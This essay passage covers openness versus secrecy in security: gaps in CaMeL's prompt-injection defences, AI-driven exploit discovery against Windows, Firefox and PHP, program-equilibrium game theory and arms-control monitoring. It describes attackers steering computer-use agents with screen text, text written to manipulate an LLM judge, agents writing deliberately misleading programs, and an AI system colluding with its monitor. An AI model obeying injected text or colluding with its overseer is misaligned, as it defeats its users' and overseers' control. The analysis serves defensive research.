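Data can leak in ways that the tags miss. Suppose a program sets x to 0 and changes it to 1 only if a secret value is "yes". If the secret is "no", the program never runs the line that would have tagged x as depending on the secret, so anyone who sees that x is still 0 learns the secret from an untagged value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies gaps of this kind in CaMeL's tracking. Security designers usually tolerate a leak of one yes-or-no answer per run, but a program that repeated such a step many times could reveal much more. The paper also warns that designers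 often loosen such guarantees to keep a system usable, and that reviewers should look hardest at those exceptions.

Three 2026 papers extend the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers groups of agents that exchange messages, where an instruction hidden in one agent's database can reach the others. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order, so that software can check a plan before running it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents are harder to protect because the right next click often depends on what the screen shows, and the screen may contain an attacker's text. The guarantee holds only if the model that reads the screen cannot influence which steps the agent takes. If it can choose between branches already in the plan, an attacker can steer the agent into any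 of them, though not outside the plan.

An attacker who reads the policies can look for harmful actions that they allow. The owner can limit this risk by keeping the policies strict and giving the agent few tools. Security still depends on the interpreter enforcing the policies correctly, and an attacker who has its source code can search it for mistakes.

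## Source code when AI searches it for flaws

CaMeL relies on ordinary software to enforce its policies, and ordinary software contains mistakes. When Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 for letting outsiders review a design, a skilled person needed a long time to find a flaw in someone else's source code, whether to repair it or exploit it. AI models now do much of this work for roughly $20 to a few thousand dollars.

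Publishing a program makes it safer only if someone finds and fixes the serious flaws before attackers use them. For any one flaw, that means

time for defenders to find it + time to write a fix + time for users to install it < time for attackers to find it + time to build an attack

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that defenders will find flaws in a cipher before the enemy does, because a secret key does little good otherwise. Cryptographers can usually meet this condition because a cipher is short, seldom changes and goes through years of public attack before anyone relies on it. Most programs are much longer and change all the time.

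### What compiled code still hides

A company that keeps its source code secret usually sends customers compiled files, which contain machine instructions without most of the names and structure that make a program readable. When the company fixes a flaw, it sends a new file, and anyone can compare the two to see what changed. This used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) cite a 2020 analysis in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* in which 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

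Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested the company's Claude Mythos Preview model on 21 flaws that Microsoft had fixed in the core of Windows. For each flaw, they gave the model the compiled files from before and after the fix, Microsoft's public list of function names, a rough machine reconstruction of the code, a comparison of the two versions and Microsoft's short public notice. Within six hours, and for about $2,200, the model wrote programs that crashed Windows using 18 of the flaws. A crash proves that the model has located the flaw and can trigger it, but an attacker usually wants more. For eight of the flaws, the model also wrote an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $2,000 each.

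The researchers ran a similar test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, whose source code is public. The table includes Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

| | Firefox, from source code | Windows, from compiled files |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws tested | 18 | 21 |
| Crashes, Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Full attacks, Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Crashes, Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Full attacks, Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |

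The table doesn't measure exactly how much secrecy helps, because the two tests used different flaws and the model saw Microsoft's notices but no equivalent for Firefox. Still, secrecy didn't stop the stronger model. Pavlovic argued that defenders should exploit attackers' limited ingenuity, but the ingenuity needed for these eight Windows flaws cost about as much as a good laptop.

Openness did have a drawback for Firefox. Mozilla, which develops the browser, puts each fix in its public code before it reaches users, and for these flaws the typical gap was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first working attack in just under an hour. Microsoft's customers can at least download a fix as soon as attackers can start studying it, although Windows' automatic update service typically takes a week to offer it to 90 percent of enrolled devices.

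Other closed systems have also become easier to read. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ окончательно разрушает «безопасность через неясность»*, describes a laptop owner who used Claude Code to take apart the laptop's built-in start-up software and unlock 55 hidden settings. Antipov also mentions a US government warning about attacks on Siemens industrial controllers that used AI-generated scripts. Such equipment had long been fairly safe because few people understood it.

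Both of Anthropic's tests started from a fix, which showed the model where to look. Finding an unknown flaw in compiled code is harder. An attacker also has nothing to compare if a company keeps the software on its own servers.

### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not need to see the fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, noticed attempted attacks within about ten minutes of developers sharing a fix for discussion, according to Willison (2026). The attackers used a disguised file path to try to reach files outside a website's public folder. Websites receive probes like these all the time, so the timing is suggestive but not conclusive.

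Madhavapeddy then ran a more direct test, giving AI agents only a rough idea of what the flaw was about. Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that an attacker could have been using the flaw well before the public fix. This is one maintainer's experience with one flaw. If it is typical, it will be hard to keep preparing fixes quietly among a few trusted people, because any of them can reveal the flaw with a one-sentence hint.

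### PHP2Shell

The custom failed publicly in October 2026 over two flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. In one, a request that hit its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment left behind half-finished data that PHP later treated as valid.

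PHP's openness had helped someone notice the problem early. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer saw the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024 while fixing another problem that outside auditors had reported. But nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software or creating a new weakness. The work stalled because the security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a way to use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The fix came out ten weeks later.

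Those ten weeks depended on many people keeping quiet. The PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the packages that people install. Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the fix therefore had to go through Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, and that cloud hosts also needed warning. Close to 100 vendors agreed to hold back until a common release time.

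One of the vendors was Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives the account of the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw itself using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. It received the full details only the next day.

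On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) reports that Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and that copies circulated after the company deleted it. The PHP team moved the release forward a day, to 21 October. Chainguard released repaired files more than six hours before everyone else, which gave attackers a fix to study while most users were still waiting for one.

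Lorenc defended the early release by saying that several security firms had confirmed attacks in the wild. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, replied that they had seen only probing, and the foundation found no working attack before the release. The accounts may differ mainly over what counts as an attack. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt four days before the fix, though it may not have succeeded. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the mass activity to shortly after the release.

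So the PHP team probably finished the fix before attackers had a working attack, but only narrowly, and many users hadn't installed it. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive the fix. Filtering companies such as Cloudflare had prepared rules in advance to block attacks on unrepaired sites. They could do this only because the PHP team had told them about the flaws, which also meant more people knew.

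### More flaws than people can fix

Public review had missed some flaws for decades. In 1998 Niels Provos added networking code to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. The code contained a mistake that could crash the machine, and it stayed in the public source code for 27 years until Mythos found it in April 2026. *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026) describes finding it again with cheaper models, including GLM 5.1, whose weights are public, at a typical cost of tens to low hundreds of dollars per audit. Provos already knew the code contained a flaw, but the price suggests that almost anyone can now afford such an audit.

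A defender who searches the same code as an attacker may still find different flaws. The security firm Echo ran three models on the same code from three widely used open-source projects and checked their results the same way. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential flaws by removing repeats and false alarms. Only one of these appeared in all three models' results, 20 appeared in two, and the other 100 each appeared in one.

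So little overlap suggests that many flaws remain. Ecologists have a way of estimating how many species a set of surveys missed, based on how many turned up in one survey and how many in two. With three surveys, the usual formula gives

(2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167

By this estimate, the three models together missed more flaws than they found. The estimate is rough because the formula treats the models as interchangeable, and it will give too high a number if each one specialises in a different kind of flaw. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, since even one model doesn't reliably repeat its own results. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced a crash on all 50 attempts for only 7 of the 18 flaws.

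The small overlap may also explain why rumours matter so much. Without a hint, the models in Echo's study searched in different places, but a rumour lets every attacker point a model at the same place. Chainguard's model found the PHP flaw the same night the company learned that one existed.

Maintainers have to check whatever the models report. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. Roughly three quarters contained something worth looking at. Other projects get a larger share of unusable reports. Since July, the PHP security team has published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. In Echo's study, the models rated 45 percent of the findings as high or critical, but only 26 percent kept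 that rating after testing.

AI has been less useful for repairs. Antipov describes a test in which the password-manager company 1Password used AI to generate 6,080 patches for six complex, recently disclosed flaws. Only 26 percent fixed the flaw completely without significantly changing what the program did. Another 53.9 percent failed to close the hole, opened a new one, or both. The remaining fifth presumably closed the hole but changed the program's behaviour. These flaws were hard, and a developer can generate and test many patches, so AI patches can still be useful despite the low success rate. But somebody has to be able to tell the good patches from the bad ones, and at the PHP project a person works on every patch.

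### Whether to close the source

Cal.com, a calendar tool with nearly a thousand contributors, closed its source in 2026. Corbridge reports in *Update #47* that the company cited the security risk of being open in the age of AI, at a time when Mythos had found thousands of flaws in open-source projects.

In *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your Open Source repositories?*, the British blogger Terence Eden says he thinks closing public repositories is pointless, because AI companies and digital archives copied the code years ago and anyone who wants to study it still can. This is a strong argument about existing public code. The copies go out of date as a company rewrites its program, but old code can survive for a long time, as the OpenBSD mistake did.

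Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that openness matters more than before, because only one organisation can find and fix the flaws in closed code, while attackers with AI are getting better at finding them from outside. Hugging Face runs a large platform for sharing open models, so it has an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic's Windows results support its claim about attackers.

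The published evidence may also make open source look worse than it is. In *Closed source also has similar problems*, posted on the Linux news site LWN, the reader nim-nim (2026) noted that announcing an attack on open software carries much less legal risk than announcing one on a proprietary product. AI firms that want to show off their models therefore have a reason to choose open-source targets.

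It also matters who has access to the search tools. Madhavapeddy complained that small projects lacked access to the best models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had become public in April, since little had changed a month after the release of GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities. After PHP2Shell and several other serious disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous. Lambert believes that open models help balance attack and defence. They let Madhavapeddy test a flaw that Claude refused to touch, though an attacker could have done the same.

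Closing the source makes most sense for a company that can afford to search its own code thoroughly and never gives out copies. A volunteer project that closed its source would lose the outsiders who find its flaws, and attackers could still examine whatever it shipped. Madhavapeddy's proposals offer a middle course. As a reader summarises them under Schneier's post, they include writing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and having network companies block attacks before users update. The program stays public, and only the unfinished fix is secret. That secret is small and expires when the fix comes out, so it is closer to a key than a hidden design is. But it can't be replaced like a key if it leaks, so the owner can only try to release the fix sooner.

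### Getting out of the race

Provos thinks defenders can't win by patching faster. The discovery of flaws now grows with spending on AI, while fixes reach users about as slowly as before. He recommends controls that limit what an attacker can do after finding any flaw, such as physical login keys, servers that can't contact outside addresses without permission, and computers that run only approved programs. He estimates that these three would have impeded about 65 percent of the incidents in a collection of public breach reports. All three can work even when attackers know about them.

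Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws than rely on faster patching. They suggest rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors. Provos expects that hardware that catches these errors will spread faster than rewritten code, because people replace their phones every few years anyway.

A developer can also use *formal verification* to prove that a program lacks a given kind of flaw, with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Writing these proofs has traditionally been slow work for experts, but AI can do some of it. AI-written proofs are easier to trust than AI-written patches because the checker rejects a bad proof. Reading a proof doesn't help an attacker with the kind of flaw it excludes.

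A proof covers only the property it states. For example, it might establish that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, but it wouldn't cover longer inputs or other kinds of mistakes. Somebody also has to write down precisely what the software must never do. That is feasible for memory errors, and probably for an interpreter like CaMeL's, which enforces short written policies. It is much harder for a neural network that has to recognise a tank, because nobody can state exactly which images show one.

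## Programs that read each other's code before they act

In most of the cases so far, one side published its system and the other read it. If both sides can read each other's programs before acting, they can also make agreements that neither would risk with an opponent whose program it couldn't read.

Game theorists usually start with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In one version, two strangers each choose between taking $1 and giving the other person $3. If both give, each gets $3. If both take, each gets $1. If one takes and the other gives, the taker gets $4 and the giver gets nothing. Taking earns a dollar more than giving whatever the other person does, so two self-interested players who meet only once both take. Giving is called *cooperating* and taking is called *defecting*.

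In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing directly. The program receives the other program's source code and then picks the action. The economist Ken Binmore discussed games of this kind in 1987 but still thought cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma irrational, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, point out. Two other researchers, McAfee and Howard, had each found or were about to find a simple program that makes it rational. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, found it again and gave the field its name. The program is:

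*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, each gets $3. A player who switches to anything else faces defection and gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program contains no secret, and an opponent who reads it learns only that the best reply is to submit the same program.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can stabilise any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if everyone else tried to minimise their payoff. That minimum is $1 in the dollar game, so the programs can enforce unfair deals as well as the equal one. For example, a deal in which one player always gives and the other gives half the time is just as stable, though the first averages $1.50 and the second $3.50.

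### Recognising a cooperator that isn't a copy

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves can fail to cooperate over trivial differences. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld notes that an extra space would make two such programs defect against each other. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

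A program could instead run the opponent's program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. With ε at 5 percent, two such programs go through an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates outright. Each program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. Someone who submits a program that always defects gets $4 in the 5 percent of cases when the opponent cooperates outright and $1 otherwise, an average of $1.15.

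This method can run forever in larger groups, because if each program simulates two others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fixed this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that sets how deep the simulations go. They also proved that without shared randomness, no program based on simulation can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's copy-checkers can. With or without shared randomness, a program must not be able to tell whether it is in a simulation, because if it could, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

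A program can also look for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe one such program, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. It searches every possible proof up to k characters long and cooperates only if it finds such a proof. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because a sound proof system can't prove that an opponent will cooperate when it won't.

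When two DUPOCs meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. This result is less obvious, because each program seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95 percent guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. It's clear from the code that if a short enough proof of P exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Löb's theorem states that a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself:

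if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

Here ⊢ means "the system can prove" and □P means "P has a proof". So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Critch had earlier proved a version of the theorem that allows for the limit on proof length.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that a program that simulates the other program and one that searches for proofs cooperate with each other. Their designers therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance.

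### Why the trusting program does worse

Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse of DUPOC, called CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, again by Löb's theorem, because a short proof that they will defect would make them do so.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles the question for a proof system in which swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another proof of the same length. Since DUPOC and CUPOD are the same program with those two words swapped, they must take opposite actions. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates. The proof-checking program Lean verified the argument.

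| Programs | Result when k is large | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC and DUPOC | Both cooperate | $3 each |
| CUPOD and CUPOD | Both defect | $1 each |
| DUPOC and CUPOD | Only CUPOD cooperates | $4 and $0 |

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from CUPOD-like policies (cooperate unless there is proof the other side will defect) to DUPOC-like ones (defect unless there is proof it will cooperate). If two states cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal, inspections could end the cooperation. This is an analogy, since governments don't search for formal proofs, but it suggests how openness between rivals could backfire even when neither has found a flaw to attack.

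DUPOC also rewards opponents for being readable. If a program cooperates but its code is too tangled for DUPOC to prove this within k characters, DUPOC defects and the program's owner gets nothing instead of $3. CUPOD, by contrast, can be exploited by code that is hard to analyze. An opponent who reads its limit k can write a program whose defection takes more than k characters to prove, and CUPOD will cooperate with it. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that does nothing but defect.

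Searching all proofs in alphabetical order would take far too long. Critch and colleagues point out that the order doesn't matter to the theorem, so the designers could put the right proof first and both programs would find it at once. A larger obstacle is that many systems are too complicated to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues expect such proofs to be difficult or impossible for a large neural network.

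A language model can read a program's code and make an informed guess about what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. However, nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader. In a second experiment, agents built on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and could read the opponent's previous program before each rewrite. Agents told to deceive wrote misleading programs, but they exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Newer models are presumably better at both reading code and writing misleading code.

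Using a language model as the reader creates another risk, because the opponent writes the text and can use it to manipulate the model. In *The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, an online experiment, participants describe their strategies in plain language, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides how each strategy divides a sum of money after reading the other player's description. A commenter predicted that the most successful entries would be text that manipulates the model. The experiment's reviewers reject obvious attempts by hand. A state that used a language model to examine a rival's code would face the same risk of prompt injection as an AI assistant that reads a stranger's email.

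Cooperation between AI systems is also not always good for others. Duclaux and colleagues worry that an AI system and the AI system assigned to monitor it could use knowledge of each other to collude. In their simulated prisoner's dilemmas, more cooperation was stable when the programs could see more of each other.

### How a readable program gets bullied

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can protect itself by defecting. Protecting itself is harder in the game of *chicken*, where two sides want the same thing and each can press its claim or yield. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

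| | Opponent yields | Opponent presses |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Press | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a program reads its opponent's code and chooses the best reply. Against a program that always presses, the best reply is to yield, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0, while the pressing program gets 4. Anyone who reads the first program's code can see this, so they have good reason to submit a program that always presses. The first program would have done better if it had been unable to read its opponent's code, because an opponent that pressed would then have risked getting 0.

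*Modal Chicken*, an online post, describes the same weakness in programs that search for proofs. CarefulBot swerves only if its opponent doesn't, so it gives way to NerveBot, which never swerves. The post also sketches AstuteBot, which drives straight if it can prove that its opponent will predict this and swerve. AstuteBot is meant to beat CarefulBot too, though the writer wasn't sure that all the proofs were right.

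A program can deter this by sometimes pressing back. Suppose it yields to any program that yields to it, but when it reads that the opponent will press, it presses too with probability p. An opponent that always presses then gets an average of

4(1 − p) + 0 × p = 4(1 − p)

Always pressing earns less than 3, the payoff when both yield, if p is more than a quarter. With p at 30 percent, it earns 2.8. The defending program gets 0.7 against an opponent that always presses, compared with 1 if it gave in every time. It loses this 0.3 only if the opponent presses anyway, and an opponent that has read the rule has no reason to.

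Here the defender benefits when the opponent can read its rule, as police do when attackers know the odds of a patrol. An opponent who couldn't see the rule wouldn't be deterred by it. The rule is public, like a cipher's design, but the random draw that decides each case has to stay secret, like the key. An opponent who could predict the draw would press only when the defender was about to yield.

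Deterrence of this kind is less attractive when a collision is a disaster. If each side got −100 when both pressed, the threat could be much smaller, because pressing would earn 4 − 104p, which falls below 3 once p is about 1 percent. But against an opponent that presses regardless, the defender's average would fall from 1 to nearly zero, and the rule would sooner or later produce the disaster. Some opponents will press regardless, because they never read the rule or because they committed before the defender did. If both sides rush to commit to pressing, both get the worst outcome.

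The same problem arises in bargaining. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. An opponent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if the other program cooperates in all four. This would give the opponent 14 and the other program 9. A program that always takes the best available deal accepts, since 9 is better than 8, and opponents who can read its code will never offer it anything better. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. A program could follow this rule by accepting the deal slightly less than two thirds of the time and otherwise defecting in every round, which leaves the opponent with slightly under 12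 on average.

The rule requires each program to have a definition of a fair deal, and Yudkowsky doesn't supply one. Two programs with different definitions will each refuse some of the other's offers, and both will lose by it. Without these refusals, though, a program could profit by inventing a self-serving definition.

### What else the code gives away

A program with a sound strategy may still have mistakes in its code. Tennenholtz avoided this problem by assuming that a program with faulty syntax gives its owner a very low payoff, but that assumption doesn't cover programs that run normally and mishandle some unusual input. An opponent who has the source code can search for such an input, as attackers now do with ordinary software.

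Even correct code can contain numbers that its owner would prefer to hide. For example, an agent might refuse all threats except those of enormous harm. It is safest if everyone believes that it never gives in, but a rival who finds the threshold in its code can make a threat just large enough to exceed it. Similarly, if an agent stops calculating after a fixed number of steps, a rival who knows that number can construct a situation slightly too complicated for it. The threat threshold makes a poor secret key, because a rival can also discover it by making gradually larger threats.

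The agent therefore wants to prove that it will cooperate without showing its code. A proposal on an online forum uses *homomorphic encryption*, which allows someone to run a program on encrypted data without decrypting them. If A wants to convince B:

1. A encrypts its source code and sends it to B.
2. B runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The checker produces a yes or no, signed with B's secret key, but B sees only the encrypted result.
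3. B sends the result back, and A decrypts it. A makes sure that it contains only an answer and a signature, not a copy of the code.
4. A gives B the decrypted answer. B recognises the signature, which A couldn't have forged, and so knows that the answer came from the checker.

B can learn more than whether A is trustworthy, because A can't see which checker B ran. B could use the one permitted answer to find out whether A gives in to threats of a certain size, as the proposal's author accepted after a reader raised a similar point. Twenty such checks would be enough to find a threshold among a million possible values. The signature may leak more, since some signature methods let the signer make choices that a checker could use to hide parts of the code. A could avoid these problems by running a checker that both sides had agreed on and giving B a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing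 beyond the result.

B still has no evidence that A will run the code it encrypted. The proposal treats this as a separate problem, but the cooperation depends on it. A player who can show one program and run another can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, in which neither can read the other's code. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect.

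The forum proposal also suggests that A could show B its record in past games. The results would be public under anonymous labels, and A would prove to B alone that one of the labels belongs to it. This avoids revealing any code, but an agent with several labels could show only the one with the best record, and a good record in small matters is weak evidence of how an agent will act in a large one.

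### Sending a delegate

In another forum proposal, each side keeps its real system out of the exchange and instead writes a small negotiating program, its delegate, and submits it to a sealed computer called the *arena*. The two delegates read each other's code there and reach an agreement, and the arena reveals only the verdict. Each side's real system can remain unreadable, and humans could use the same procedure. Each side has a reason to keep its delegate short and clear, so that the other's delegate can trust it.

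Using a delegate deals well with the difficulty of proving things about neural networks, since the delegate can be an ordinary program of a few pages. It also protects the owners' systems from a search for bugs. It doesn't protect a delegate that simply makes the best reply, because the opposing delegate can still read it and press for concessions. The verdicts can also leak information. An owner allowed to negotiate repeatedly could change its demands slightly each time to find the most the other side will accept.

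Both sides also have to trust the arena to run the programs they submitted and erase everything except the verdict. That is a lot of trust to place in a computer that one of them, or a third party, built.

Critics of the proposal object that nothing forces the owners to honour what their delegates agree. An owner could submit an honest delegate that knows nothing of the owner's plans, collect the concessions, and then break the agreement. Supporters reply that the proposal is meant for parties who already expect to honour the result. But whether to honour it may itself be a prisoner's dilemma between the owners, who can't read each other as their delegates can.

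In Tennenholtz's game the question doesn't arise, because the program's output is the player's action. A delegate has the same power only if it controls whatever the agreement is about. Two parties trading digital money could give their delegates control of the accounts, so that the delegates' decision takes effect automatically. Two states negotiating over weapons or AI systems can't easily hand those over to a program, and would need some other way to check that each side did what its delegate promised.

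## Inspecting a rival state's AI without learning how to attack it

Two states can't put their weapons or AI systems under the control of a negotiating program, so each needs another way to check that the other keeps its promises. They could send inspectors, but an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though a deal would save both sides the cost of an arms race.

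### Two conditions on monitoring

In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly arm. Let τ be the chance that A notices a secret weapons programme in any one period. More intrusive inspections raise τ. A deal can last only if

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

If the level of inspection is below τ_min, B would expect to get away with cheating. If it is above τ_max, A would learn so much about B's forces that attacking or out-arming B would serve A better than keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call these limits the transparency requirement and the security requirement. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

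The lower limit comes from B's temptation to cheat. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, k its cost, and G how much better off B would be with the new weapons than under punishment. S is what the two states save by avoiding a war or an arms race, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. B can be trusted if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most A can take from B in response, multiplied by the chance that A discovers the cheating, either because the weapons appear or because inspectors catch the programme first.

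For the upper limit, let T be the total value of a lasting peace to both states. W(τ) is what A could get by turning on B with the help of everything the inspectors had seen, and R is what B could get by expelling them and arming openly. The deal can satisfy both sides only if

1 + δW(τ) + R ≤ T

where the 1 is the value of the current period, before A can act.

To illustrate how the limits interact with invented numbers, suppose T is 100 and δ is 0.99. A conflict today would give A 60 and B 30, but a newly armed B would get 80. A secret programme costs 1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time, and A can detect nothing without inspections. If every 10 percentage points of detection also shift 1 unit of the conflict payoff from B to A, a deal is possible when τ is between 37 and 60 percent. If they shift 2 units, no deal is possible, because τ would have to be both at least 43 percent and at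 most 30 percent.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections leaked nothing useful, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could raise τ until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

### Inspections that failed and one that worked

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, so he had good reason to fear inspections even with no weapons to hide. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

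Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so a naval treaty needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were.

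The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how two rivals agreed on inspections that limited what each could learn about the other's weapons. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators settled on much narrower access, with a sensor at one missile factory that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure.

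The arms races Coe and Vaynman cover account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose these cases themselves and rely largely on what officials said at the time, so their evidence shows that the trade-off mattered in some very large arms races but doesn't show how often it prevents a deal.

### Monitoring large training runs

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this argument to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He imagines that the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, and to open it to monitoring. Both could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent, because a state that expected this would lose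 by warning its rival.

Large training runs are fairly easy to notice because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But the same chips may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such mixed uses affect the prospects for agreement. In Daley's account of their work, missile silos are easy to tell from civilian buildings, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI cluster falls somewhere in between. An inspector checking that a run stayed below an agreed limit might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and usage records, which would also show how quickly the state can mobilise its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

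Daley worries mainly about a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, so its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying. The rival then asks for more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI tools for analysing the records make it easier to detect cheating, but they can also make agreement harder because they extract more secrets from the same data, including data that the rival stored years earlier.

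In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lets inspectors reach τ_min with less access, but it also raises W(τ), which lowers τ_max. Whether a deal becomes easier depends on which effect is larger. Daley doesn't estimate either effect, so he has identified a risk but hasn't shown that it will prevent agreement.

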